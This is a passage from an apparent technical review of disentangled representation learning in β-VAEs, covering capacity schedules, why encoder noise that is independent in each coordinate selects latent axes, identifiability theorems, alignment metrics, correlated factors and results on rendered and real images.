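Sankarapandian and Kulis (2021), in *β-Annealed Variational Autoencoder for glitches*, got a similar sequence on dSprites. When they lowered β from 100 to 1 during training, coordinates became active one at a time. *Residual spectral instabilities in representation learning* (2026) describes the reverse process mathematically. As the relative penalty grows, coordinates can stop carrying information at different penalty values, leaving intermediate states in which only some are active.

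Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DEFT*, measured when each factor enters the code. They took a random image, varied one factor through all its values, and trained a model on the resulting images while lowering β from a high value to 1. They recorded the threshold β at which the code first carried a noticeable amount of information, and repeated this 50 times per factor. On dSprites and its colored version, the thresholds for different factors barely overlapped, and orientation entered last. On a noisier variant called Scream, three factors had similar thresholds, although the dataset has the same independent factors. Changing the rest of the image can therefore remove the threshold differences that the rising-C schedule relies on. With that schedule, 80% of their runs on Scream failed to reach even a low alignment score.

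Wu and colleagues also found that factors do not always stay in the coordinates that first encode them. Burgess and colleagues had hoped that increasing capacity would add new factors and leave the old ones in place. But when Wu and colleagues followed the schedule on dSprites, the coordinate with the most information about size began to lose it after about 50,000 steps. They call this information diffusion, in which information about one factor spreads across several coordinates as capacity grows. Meanwhile, the actual amount of information in the code fell further behind C.

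Sankarapandian and Kulis report scores that fit this account. They used the mutual information gap, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much more information the best coordinate carries about each factor than the second-best, averaged over factors. On dSprites, the score was 0.334 with C = 5, 0.025 with C = 25 and 0.014 with C = 100. Even the highest score is modest, since a code that recorded the two position factors perfectly and nothing else would score 0.4.

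One response is to stop widening the bottleneck during training. In *Variational Autoencoders with Decremental Information Bottleneck for Disentanglement*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2023) trained a loosely limited code together with a tightly limited one, with each coordinate in one a rescaled copy of a coordinate in the other. On dSprites, horizontal and vertical position separated cleanly, but shape, size and orientation were still difficult to separate.

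## Why latent coordinates line up with factors, and when they cannot

One objection to the third premise, that each factor gets its own coordinate, is that rate-distortion theory does not favor one coordinate system over another. Applying an invertible function to the code leaves its mutual information unchanged, so an information limit alone gives no reason to encode loudness and pitch separately rather than as their sum and difference.

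Replacing mutual information with the KL penalty of a VAE does not settle whether latent coordinates line up with factors, because the standard normal reference distribution is the same in every direction. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proves that rotating the codes, and adjusting the decoder to undo the rotation, leaves the evidence lower bound unchanged.

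Their proof lets the encoder's noise rotate along with the code. A standard VAE encoder cannot do that, because its noise is independent in each coordinate and so has a diagonal covariance matrix. This diagonal noise gives the coordinates a preferred direction. Rolínek and colleagues assume that researchers adopted it because it made the computation easy, which is the accident in their title.

### The cost of a rotation

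Suppose loudness and pitch are independent standard normal factors, and a recording consists of two measurements, each with independent noise of variance 1. One unit of loudness moves the first measurement by 3, and one unit of pitch moves the second by 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior (the distribution of the factors given a recording) has a precision, or one divided by the variance, of 1 + 3² = 10 for loudness and 1 + 1² = 2 for pitch. The recording gives a more precise estimate of loudness because loudness affects it more.

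If the two coordinates are loudness and pitch, an encoder with noise variances of 1/10 and 1/2 matches the posterior exactly. At β = 1 the evidence lower bound then equals the log probability of the data, so this choice of axes does not loosen the bound.

Now rotate the code by 45 degrees, so that each coordinate mixes loudness and pitch equally. The model still assigns the same probability to every recording. But the posterior's precision matrix now has 6s on the diagonal and 4s off it, which means that the uncertainties in the two coordinates are correlated. The posterior is a tilted ellipse, and independent noise can only produce an upright one. The best it can do is a precision of 6 in each coordinate, which lowers the bound by

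½ ln(product of the diagonal entries / determinant) = ½ ln(36/20) = 0.29 nats

per recording. About 0.16 of this comes from a higher KL term and 0.13 from a larger reconstruction error. Training therefore favors turning the coordinates back toward loudness and pitch, although the pressure fades as they get close. A code that is 10 degrees off loses only 0.04 nats.

If both factors affected the measurements equally, with precisions of 6 and 6, the posterior would be round. Independent noise would match it at any angle, so rotating the axes would not raise the loss and their direction would be arbitrary. When the precisions are nearly equal, the axes are only weakly determined. With precisions of 6.5 and 5.5, a 45-degree rotation raises the loss by less than 0.004 nats. This makes precise the hypothesis of Burgess and colleagues that factors separate because they benefit from being encoded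 with different amounts of precision.

*On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (Kumar and Poole, 2020) shows that the argument does not depend on the decoder being linear. When the reference distribution is standard normal and independent Gaussian noise can match the posterior, a rotation preserves that match only if the coordinates it mixes have equal noise variances. If all the variances differ, only reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs preserves it. To test this, Kumar and Poole generated 4,000 two-dimensional points by mixing two Gaussian factors of unequal influence, applying a nonlinear function and adding noise. They then trained many VAEs for different lengths of time. When the posterior noise was independent across coordinates, the runs that reached better objective values converged on a single orientation.

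### Perpendicular effects on the image

In a nonlinear decoder, the effect of a coordinate changes from image to image. The Jacobian describes these effects near one image. Each of its columns lists how much every pixel changes when one coordinate increases slightly. Rolínek and colleagues show that independent noise pushes the columns toward being orthogonal, which means that multiplying any two columns pixel by pixel and adding the products gives zero.

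Their argument starts from the reconstruction error that noise adds, which for each coordinate is its noise variance times the squared length of its column. The KL penalty in effect limits the total precision, and the error is smallest when coordinates with longer columns get more of it, so that every coordinate adds the same error. The error that remains depends on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the code changes these lengths but not the volume that the columns span. The product equals that volume when the columns are perpendicular and is larger otherwise. In their worked example with two coordinates, a 45-degree rotation raised the smallest achievable error from 24.5 to 52.4.

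For a linear decoder, this leads to the axes of principal component analysis. A nonlinear VAE does something similar around each image separately. The proof assumes that every coordinate is either precise or pure noise that the decoder ignores. On dSprites, the simplified penalty based on this assumption stayed within 3% of the real one for more than 90% of training.

Suppose an image shows a white square on a black background. Moving the square to the right turns pixels white along its right edge and black along its left edge, while enlarging it turns pixels white along both. If we multiply the two changes at each pixel, the products are positive on the right and negative on the left, so they cancel, and position and size have perpendicular effects. Horizontal and vertical movements also have perpendicular effects, but so do movements along the two diagonals, because the square's vertical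 and horizontal edges are equally long. Perpendicularity therefore separates size from position, but as in the earlier case of equal precisions, it doesn't determine whether the position coordinates should run along the sides of the image or along its diagonals.

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, worked out the size of the pressure when the decoder assumes almost no observation noise. With the best possible encoder, the evidence lower bound approaches

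ln p(x) − [sum of ln(column lengths) − ln(volume spanned by the columns)]

The bracketed term is zero when the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. In the loudness and pitch example, the penalty for a 45-degree rotation grows from 0.29 nats to ln(5/3), or 0.51 nats, as the measurement noise shrinks toward zero.

The proof requires an invertible decoder with as many latent coordinates as the data have dimensions, and VAEs for images don't have one. Reizinger and colleagues extend the result to the β-VAE, but only when β is small compared with the decoder's precision, and they leave open whether people train β-VAEs in that range. This matters for the claim about information limits because the theory is strongest where there is least compression.

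Reizinger and colleagues also trained an ordinary VAE on images of shapes that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size and color. In the best model, each factor had a coordinate that correlated with it at 0.93 or more. They left out shape and rotation, which earlier work had found troublesome. In a separate test on synthetic data, they altered a generator so that its factors' effects were no longer perpendicular, and the VAEs recovered the factors less well. They suspect that their success came from choosing data sets in which the effects are roughly perpendicular.

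### Why independent coordinates are not enough

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) gives a counterexample to the view, shared by Higgins and colleagues and many other researchers, that alignment comes from the independent coordinates of the reference distribution. The counterexample is the normalizing flow, an invertible network that learns to turn data into independent Gaussian numbers without adding noise or losing information. The paper shows that a flow's training objective contains the same penalty on dependence between coordinates as a VAE's. Yet standard flows do not generally produce factor-aligned codes.

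Simon and colleagues then tested the pressure toward perpendicular effects by adding it to flows and removing it from VAEs. On simulated data with three, six or nine factors, ordinary flows fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors, while flows with a penalty on non-perpendicular effects did much better and often recovered them almost perfectly. In the VAE test, they replaced a β-VAE's independent noise with noise from a flow, which can be correlated across coordinates. The mutual information gap fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on 3DShapes, a set of simple rendered scenes.

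Rolínek and colleagues had earlier made a similar change by letting the encoder output a full covariance matrix. On dSprites, the alignment score dropped from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. In both experiments the altered encoder was more flexible than the original, so a lack of flexibility cannot explain the drop.

The structure of the noise can also produce partial alignment. Kumar and Poole trained VAEs on handwritten digits and allowed correlated noise within groups of two or three coordinates, but not between groups. In many cases, the coordinates' effects on the decoder's output were close to perpendicular between groups but not within them.

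### The impossibility theorem

These results explain why a VAE settles on particular axes, but not why those axes should match the generative factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can guarantee this match from unlabeled data alone.

Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors z with a probability density. It states that infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z, even though almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every original factor.

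The proof is short when the factors are standard normal:

1. Choose an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that has no zero entries, and let z′ = Az.
2. Linear combinations of Gaussian variables are Gaussian, and the covariance of z′ is AAᵀ, the identity matrix. So the coordinates of z′ are also independent and standard normal.
3. The derivative of the i-th coordinate of z′ with respect to the j-th factor is the matrix entry Aᵢⱼ, which is not zero. Every new coordinate mixes all the old factors.
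4. If a function g turns z into an image, then g(A⁻¹z′) turns z′ into the same image.

The distribution of images is therefore the same whether the true factors are z or z′. A method that uses only images cannot determine which set is the true one. If it is z′, a code aligned with z mixes the true factors.

The problem remains when the reference distribution is not round. In that case, Locatello and colleagues replace each factor with its percentile, convert the percentiles to Gaussian numbers, rotate those, and then reverse the first two steps. The result has the original distribution but mixes all the factors.

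A VAE can have preferred axes without contradicting the theorem. The theorem concerns what can be inferred from the distribution of the data, whereas the VAE objective also depends on how well independent noise fits the posterior. In the earlier example, the VAE's latents align with loudness and pitch because their precisions are 10 and 2. If the true factors were instead two independent quantities, each an equal mixture of loudness and pitch, the recordings would be identical. The VAE would still return loudness and pitch every time, even though they would not be the true factors.

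*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. A model has statistical identifiability if retraining it gives the same code, up to simple changes such as reordering. It has structural identifiability if the code also matches the variables that produced the data. Independent noise can help with statistical identifiability, but structural identifiability needs an assumption about the world.

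Even the first holds only for models that reach the best value of the objective. Kumar and Poole point out that real training runs may stop at worse solutions, which is one possible reason β-VAEs with different random starts align to different degrees.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that alignment requires inductive biases in both the model and the data, and that these must agree. The model's bias has to select a particular solution, and the data's structure has to make that solution the true one. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit, so they don't rule out alignment in practice.

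### Assumptions that make factors recoverable

Several later theorems specify structure that would be enough. They differ in what they require of the data.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each observation comes with side information, a second observed variable u such as a class label or a time index. The factors must be independent once u is known, and their distributions must change with u. Different settings of the factors must also produce different observations, apart from noise.

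For example, suppose that half the recordings are conversation and half are singing. In conversation, loudness has a variance of 4 and pitch a variance of 1, and in singing the two are reversed. Over all the recordings, the sum of loudness and pitch is uncorrelated with their difference. But within each kind, the covariance of the sum and the difference equals the variance of loudness minus that of pitch, which is 3 for conversation and −3 for singing. A code whose coordinates must be independent within each kind therefore can't use the sum and the difference. If the label changed only the averages and the two variances were equal, this covariance would be zero within each kind and wouldn't rule out the sum and the difference. Khemakhem and colleagues also note that a linear mixture of the factors can remain when only the means change.

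The method is a VAE whose reference distribution depends on u. When its conditions hold, it recovers the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. *I Don't Need u (2021)* lists further requirements for the guarantee, which are unlimited data, an infinitely flexible generative model, an encoder that can represent the true posterior, and training that reaches the global optimum. In practice, the hardest requirement to meet may be having a suitable recorded u. These labels don't have to name the factors, but the method needs them in addition to the images.

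Without using side information, Simon and colleagues assume that the factors have perpendicular effects on the observation everywhere, and add a technical condition that excludes structure visible only when several factors vary together. They prove that this determines the factors, up to their order and a separate transformation of each, if the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian. The factors can also be correlated if each has a limited range and every combination of values can occur. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is possible.

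The second requirement, that coordinates combine freely, rules out some coordinates whose effects are perpendicular. A ball's distance and direction from the center of a square field have perpendicular effects, and so do its coordinates parallel to the field's sides. But the largest distances occur only toward the corners, so distance and direction cannot combine freely. Diagonal coordinates fail for a similar reason, since a ball at one end of a diagonal has no room to move along the other. The positions in dSprites fill a square evenly, which may help explain why β-VAEs separate horizontal from vertical position even though both affect the image equally.

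The theorem is partly true by definition, because Simon and colleagues include perpendicular effects in their definition of a concept. If two properties that people distinguish have overlapping effects on the pixels, the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to separate them.

*Distinct mechanisms.* *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by how they act on the observation and assumes almost nothing about how often their values occur, so the factors may be correlated. Under its strictest criterion, different factors must affect different pixels. A weaker criterion lets the affected pixels overlap as long as neither factor's set contains the other's, but it also limits how many pixels the learned coordinates may affect. Other criteria rely on sparsity or on how the factors interact in higher derivatives. In each case, the learned decoder must meet the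 same criterion as the true generator, and no true factor may be divisible into smaller parts that also meet it.

Two objects that never overlap satisfy the strictest criterion, but the position and size of a single square do not. Enlarging the square changes pixels along all four edges, including every pixel that a small sideways movement changes, so the weaker criterion fails too. Matthes and colleagues allow a factor to have several dimensions, and their theorem allows any invertible remapping within a factor. In a scene with separate objects, the strictest criterion could therefore give each object its own block of coordinates without separating its position from its size.

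### What the information limit adds

Alignment does not require an information limit. The flows that Simon and colleagues trained lose no information. Nelson and colleagues also drop the special penalty on the decoder's effects. They train a plain autoencoder with weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, and then apply independent component analysis, which rotates the code to make its coordinates as independent as possible. Their theory assumes that the factors are independent and not Gaussian, and that equal steps in the factors produce nearly equal changes in the data. Sliding a white square across an image fits the last assumption well, since each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is.

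On four image data sets, this method did better on average than a β-VAE at keeping each coordinate to one factor, but worse at keeping each factor in one coordinate. Nelson and colleagues used labels to choose the settings, so the comparison shows the best each method can achieve.

Within a VAE, though, the weight β on the KL term affects how strongly training favors alignment. Kumar and Poole note that for a Gaussian decoder, multiplying the KL term by β is equivalent to assuming that the observations have β times as much noise. In the loudness and pitch example, the two measurements have total variances of 10 and 2, and the precisions of the best model become 10/β and 2/β. Rotating its code by 45 degrees still wastes 0.29 nats, because the ratio of the precisions has not changed. But each wasted nat now adds β to the loss, so the total penalty is 0.29β. It is close to zero when β is small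 and reaches 0.59 at β = 2, where pitch drops out of the code and leaves no second factor to align. This matches the tendency of alignment scores to peak at an intermediate β, although a linear model with two factors is much simpler than an image model.

Capacity determines which factors enter the code and how large the penalty is for a misaligned code, but the preferred axes come from noise that is independent in each coordinate. An encoder with an equally tight capacity limit but freely correlated noise could keep the same information with its coordinates at an arbitrary angle to the factors. Whether the preferred axes match the generative factors depends on how the factors affect the observation and which combinations of them occur in the data.

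## Results on correlated factors, realistic renderings and photographs

Benchmarks such as dSprites make alignment easier in four ways. They have few factors, and the factors are independent because every combination of their values occurs equally often. Most of the factors change many pixels, so a code has to record them to keep the pixel-by-pixel error low. Researchers also know each image's true factor values, so they can score a code and pick the best of many training runs. Photographs rarely offer any of these advantages. Most experiments beyond dSprites remove only one or two at a time, which helps researchers trace each failure to its cause.

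### How alignment scores work

Most scores start from a table that gives, for each factor and each coordinate, the share of the factor's uncertainty that the coordinate removes. This share is their mutual information divided by the factor's entropy. Suppose that images vary in size and color, and a code has three coordinates:

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
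| Color | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The mutual information gap takes the difference between the entries for the best and second-best coordinates in each row, then averages these differences. The difference is 0.1 for size and 0.8 for color, so the score is 0.45.

Modularity compares entries within a column. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, compute it by dividing each coordinate's largest entry by its column total and averaging over coordinates. They rescale the average so that the score is 0 when every coordinate mixes all factors equally and 1 when each coordinate carries a single factor. In the example, the three ratios are 1, 0.8 and 1, which average 0.93, so the score is (0.93 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.87.

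The same code therefore has a mediocre gap but good modularity, because the gap penalizes splitting size between two coordinates and modularity does not. A code can also do better on the gap than on modularity. If its only active coordinate removed 60% of the uncertainty about size and 60% of the uncertainty about color, its gap would be 0.6 and its modularity 0. Modularity is closer to what "factor-aligned" means, since it measures whether each coordinate responds to only one factor.

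Such disagreements also occur in trained models. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on Shapes3D (also known as 3DShapes), a dataset of simple rendered scenes, whose traversals look about equally good. The first has a mutual information gap of 0.66 and the second 0.33. Another score, which like modularity penalizes coordinates that mix factors, reverses the order, at 0.77 and 0.94. Small differences between published scores therefore mean little.

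### Random seeds and the choice of a model

In their original study, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. They compared six methods, including the β-VAE and the rising-capacity model of Burgess and colleagues. All six are VAEs with some added pressure toward alignment, and each was tested at six strengths. They repeated every setting with 50 random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and the other chance elements of training. Their extended study added an eighth data set and brought the total to over 14,000 models.

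The six methods' scores overlapped heavily, and none was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed, so a lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

This would matter less if researchers could recognize a lucky run without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried reconstruction error, the KL term, the evidence lower bound and the dependence between coordinates, but none of them reliably tracked alignment. They also tried choosing a setting where labels were available and reusing it elsewhere, and counted how often it did at least as well as a randomly chosen setting:

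- 81.9% of the time when only the random seed changed
- 59.6% when the data set changed as well
- 52.7% when both the data set and the alignment score changed

Choosing at random would succeed about half the time. Good settings carried over consistently only from dSprites to its colored version. So when the factors are unknown, someone who trains 50 models has no dependable way to choose which one to inspect.

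The rising-capacity model did not stand out. It was much more sensitive to its settings than the other methods, and it performed poorly on a version of dSprites with random patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* as backgrounds. The factors of the shape are still independent in these images, but most of the pixel error comes from the background, and the study's reconstructions lost the shape. These images lack an advantage of the usual benchmarks, where the factors account for most of what changes in the image.

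The study also found a problem with inspecting the encoder's means, as researchers usually do. Training pushes coordinates toward independence after the encoder has added noise to these means. In the β-VAE, a higher β made the noisy coordinates less dependent on one another but the means more dependent. The means of the rising-capacity model were very strongly dependent. Independent noise can hide correlations in the means because it increases each coordinate's variance without changing the covariances.

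A smaller experiment led to a similar conclusion about rising capacity. In *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019) combined a rising-capacity schedule with six methods on simple renderings of a robot arm. The mutual information gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.21, and judging by the traversals, no model truly separated the factors. The method with the lowest total score had some of the more promising traversals. Abdi and colleagues had little time for training and did not search the settings thoroughly, so better results may have been possible.

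### Factors that vary together

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses height and foot length to explain why correlation is a problem for VAEs. Tall people tend to have long feet, though we can imagine a tall person with short feet. A VAE's reference distribution treats the coordinates as independent, so if one coordinate stood for height and another for foot length, the model would generate tall people with short feet far more often than they occur in the data.

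Träuble and colleagues prove that when the true factors are correlated, a model with independent coordinates can match the data distribution exactly only if its code mixes the factors. An aligned code therefore fits worse than a mixed one. This goes further than the impossibility theorem, under which the two can fit equally well when the factors are independent.

A capacity limit can add to the problem. Suppose that height and foot length each have variance 1 and that their correlation is 0.9. The direction in which both increase together has variance 1.9, and the direction in which one increases while the other decreases has variance 0.1. By the water-filling rule for squared error, the best code uses its first 1.47 nats on a single coordinate for overall size. It starts to record whether someone's feet are long for their height only when it has more capacity than that.

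To measure the effect, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, most of them on versions of standard data sets in which one pair of factors was correlated. The two factors were roughly proportional, and a parameter σ set how far they deviated from exact proportionality, relative to their range. Each entry in the table is a score for how hard it is to separate the pair, averaged over 180 models. Higher scores mean more mixing.

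| Correlated pair | Strong correlation (σ = 0.2) | Medium (σ = 0.4) | Weak (σ = 0.7) | None | Other pairs in the same data (at σ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

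The effect is large on Shapes3D and small on the other two sets, where the models separated the pair less well to begin with. With strong correlation on Shapes3D, one coordinate typically moved both factors along the line of correlation and another moved them across it, as in the example of height and feet. Weakly correlated factors stayed mostly separate. Standard scores averaged over all the factors did not reveal the mixing, so a model can score well even if its coordinates mix the two factors that a person most needs to tell apart.

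The models had still learned a good deal about the individual factors. In one case Träuble and colleagues showed a model combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, and it reconstructed them well. Its codes for these images extended the tilted grid that the training images formed. The models failed to align their axes with the factors, and this was a direct result of the factors no longer being independent.

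A little extra information about the factors can correct the axes. With labels for 100 images, a linear regression on the two mixed coordinates reduced the Shapes3D score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels reduced it only slightly further, to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differ in a single factor, without telling the model which one, often produced perfect alignment scores even under strong correlation. Träuble and colleagues suggest that neighboring video frames could supply such pairs, since little changes between frames, but a collection of unrelated photographs has neither pairs nor labels.

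### Robot cameras and rendered rooms

Other data sets keep the factors independent and known but make the images more complicated. MPI3D contains camera images of a real robot arm. Falcor3D shows a rendered living room. Isaac3D shows a rendered kitchen with nine factors, including a robot's position, the camera's height and the direction of the light.

Penalizing information more heavily doesn't reliably improve alignment on these images. In the tests reported in *L-VAE*, raising β from 1 to 2 improved alignment on dSprites, and the results on Falcor3D were similar. On MPI3D, however, lower values of β tended to give better alignment, and on Isaac3D alignment declined as β rose.

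Hsu and colleagues compared the β-VAE with several other methods on these three datasets and Shapes3D. Their own method, the quantized-latent autoencoder, rounds each coordinate to the nearest of ten learned values and uses unusually strong weight decay. The small set of values and the pressure toward simplicity are meant to make the decoder give each value a consistent meaning.

In March 2026, Nelson and colleagues followed the same protocol for their plain autoencoder with independent component analysis (ICA) and took the β-VAE figures from the earlier paper. They left the quantized autoencoder out of their comparison. The table below puts the modularity scores together.

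| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| β-TCVAE (extra penalty only on dependence between coordinates) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Plain autoencoder followed by ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Quantized-latent autoencoder | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

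A modularity of 0.60 on Isaac3D means that a typical coordinate's main factor accounts for about 64% of its column total. The other 36% is spread over the other eight factors, so a person who changed that coordinate would often see several things change. For the quantized autoencoder, the main factor's share is about 80%.

These are also close to best-case figures, because both groups used labels to choose the settings. Hsu and colleagues worry that they may have tailored their method to the benchmarks, where the factors take discrete values, much like their model's codes, and the images contain almost no noise. They say they do not fully understand why the method works so well.

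The β-VAE scores well above the plain autoencoder, so its noisy, penalized code helps. But several comparisons suggest that the amount of information in the code is not the main reason.

Hsu and colleagues also measured how well a linear model can predict the factors from all the coordinates together. The β-VAE and the plain autoencoder both scored 0.81 on average. The factors were thus about equally easy to read from either code as a whole, but the codes differed in how they divided the factors among coordinates.

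ICA is more direct evidence for the same point, since it adds no noise and no penalty on information. In the experiments of Nelson and colleagues, average modularity rose from 0.39 to 0.65 after ICA. The β-TCVAE keeps the ordinary VAE penalty but applies its extra weight only to dependence between coordinates, and its average is almost the same as the β-VAE's.

The quantized autoencoder limits information only loosely. Ten values per coordinate allow at most 2.3 nats each. Hsu and colleagues used twice as many coordinates as factors, so the limit for Isaac3D is 41 nats, about three times what it takes to identify one dSprites image. When they removed the weight decay but kept this limit, the average modularity fell from 0.76 to 0.63. When they instead made all the coordinates share one list of values, it fell to 0.68. Both versions still beat the plain autoencoder, so the rounding helps,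 but models with the same kind of limit can differ considerably in alignment.

Every method in the table has its lowest score on MPI3D, the only one of the four datasets made with a real camera. ICA raises the score of Nelson and colleagues' plain autoencoder only from 0.42 to 0.44 on MPI3D, but more than doubles it on Shapes3D. MPI3D has independent, labeled factors, so neither correlation nor missing labels can explain the low scores. A likelier cause is that some factors change few pixels. Locatello and colleagues note that the objects in MPI3D are small and that their shapes are sometimes hard to make out in the reconstructions.

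*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) introduces a newer competing method, which looks for abrupt jumps in how often factor values occur and aligns these jumps with the axes. The method is competitive on Shapes3D, but it has so far been tested only on rendered images, and the paper leaves real-world data to future work.

### Photographs

Nobody has a list of the factors behind an ordinary photograph, so researchers cannot compute the usual alignment scores. In *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2024) list this among the field's unsolved problems, along with the field's reliance on labels and synthetic data. They combine a β-VAE with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and let the capacity target rise as the image becomes clearer.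 To judge the result without labels, they track how parts of the picture move when one coordinate changes. This shows whether the change is visually coherent but not whether the coordinate matches a true factor.

Much of the other evidence consists of images that researchers judge by eye. *L-VAE*, for example, reports numerical scores for its synthetic data sets and MPI3D, but only example images for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits.

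Recent papers also question whether one coordinate per factor is the right goal for such images. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) notes that a property such as age or hair color may need several coordinates, and uses labels after training to group them. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) assumes that the target factors are known in advance, but acknowledges that real ones may be unknown or much more complicated. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) abandons aligned coordinates for artworks, arguing that style and content interact. These papers give reasons for choosing a different method but don't test whether aligned coordinates fail. Still, their reasons all concern the benchmarks' short list of simple factors.

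Nelson and colleagues tested axes on real images without knowing the factors. They used a large autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells, whose codes mix biological differences with differences between experiments. They trained a classifier to detect from the code whether cells had undergone a particular genetic change, and tested it on plates of cells it had not seen in training. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For changes to the gene MTOR, the classifier scored 0.663 with the original code, 0.690 after the code was rescaled to remove correlations, and 0.705 after ICA. Randomly rotating the rescaled code gave 0.679. The pattern was similar for the five other genes tested. The choice of axes therefore made a small but consistent difference on real images, with no limit on information.

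The most direct evidence from everyday photographs concerns color. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examines the autoencoders inside text-to-image models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2. These autoencoders turn a picture into a coarse grid with 4 to 32 numbers, or channels, at each position. The researchers added the same amount to one channel at every position and decoded the result. Small changes shifted the colors in a consistent direction without changing the content, while larger ones also altered edges and textures.

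Each channel usually shifted a mixture of colors rather than a single color, and two different channels could both turn an image green. The exception was a set of autoencoders with only three channels, in which one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled opponent-color axes, such as red to green and blue to yellow. Removing the correlations from the colors of natural scenes gives the same kind of axes, so the data make such axes more likely.

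An information limit cannot explain much of this. The VAEs in text-to-image models use a β of about one millionth, so they barely penalize information. The three-channel pattern also appeared in plain autoencoders, which are limited in width but have neither noise nor a penalty on information. The account by Rolínek and colleagues, in which independent noise selects the axes, predicts the result for the VAE but not for the plain autoencoder.

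For models with more channels, Santamaria and colleagues recovered three color directions by measuring how each channel affects color and then applying a form of principal component analysis. Steering the image generator FLUX along these directions produced the requested color in 81% of cases on one of a benchmark's two color systems, compared with 52% for an earlier method. On the other system, the earlier method did better, 48% to 43%. The directions are useful, but finding them required a search after training, which an information limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

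Color in photographs also has some of the advantages of a benchmark factor. It has only three dimensions, affects every pixel, and has standard measurement scales. The study did not test whether properties without these advantages, such as an object's pose or identity, have their own channels.

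## Whether the information kept is what people look for

The fourth premise, that people can inspect the coordinates of a limited code, requires that the code keep the information people want and that they can read it from the coordinates. A high alignment score guarantees neither. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) describes a β-VAE that scored 100% on the metric of Higgins and colleagues even though it had only three active coordinates, two for position and one for size, and completely ignored orientation.

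### A warning light against a bright background

Suppose a camera takes pictures of a machine. The brightness of the background varies a lot between pictures, and so does a warning light that covers only a few pixels. We can model the two as independent Gaussian variables. Measured by their effect on the total squared pixel error, the background has a variance of 100 and the light has a variance of 0.01.

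Under reverse water-filling, the best code describes only the background until the error in its description of the background falls to 0.01. That takes ½ ln(100/0.01) = 4.6 nats, enough to distinguish about 100 levels of brightness. A code with less capacity than this has a coordinate perfectly aligned with brightness but contains no information about the light.

The order reverses under an error measure that counts errors in the light a million times as much. The light's effective variance is then 10,000, and the first 2.3 nats go to the light alone. If only the light depends on the machine's temperature, an information bottleneck with that temperature as its target would leave out the background at any budget.

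So someone has to know that the light matters before choosing the weight or the target. An engineer can learn this from the machine's manual, but a researcher studying what a network has learned often doesn't know in advance which features matter, because finding that out is part of the research.

Everyday compression formats avoid the problem because their designers know who will use the result. In its table of what compression discards, Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* lists frequencies outside human hearing for MP3, subtle color variations for JPEG, and a question mark for language models.

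### Digit labels in compressed codes

A code sometimes keeps the information people look for even when it wasn't trained to. Storing a black-and-white MNIST image without loss takes about 115 bits, but specifying which digit it shows takes only 3.3. In 2018, Fertig and colleagues tested whether a β-VAE that keeps a small part of the 115 bits would keep those 3.3.

They compare the problem to drawing balls from a bag of 100, 3 of them red. A friend who draws 70 balls at random will get all three red ones about a third of the time. Drawing only 10 at random would get all three about once in a thousand tries, so if the friend does it, the draw probably wasn't random.

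Fertig and colleagues trained β-VAEs without labels, using many combinations of encoder, decoder, reference distribution and β. They then trained a separate small classifier to predict the digit from each code, which gives a lower bound on how much information the code contains about the digit. As a baseline, they calculated how much label information a code would keep if it discarded information at random. A 17-nat code would keep about a fifth of the label information, or 0.7 bits.

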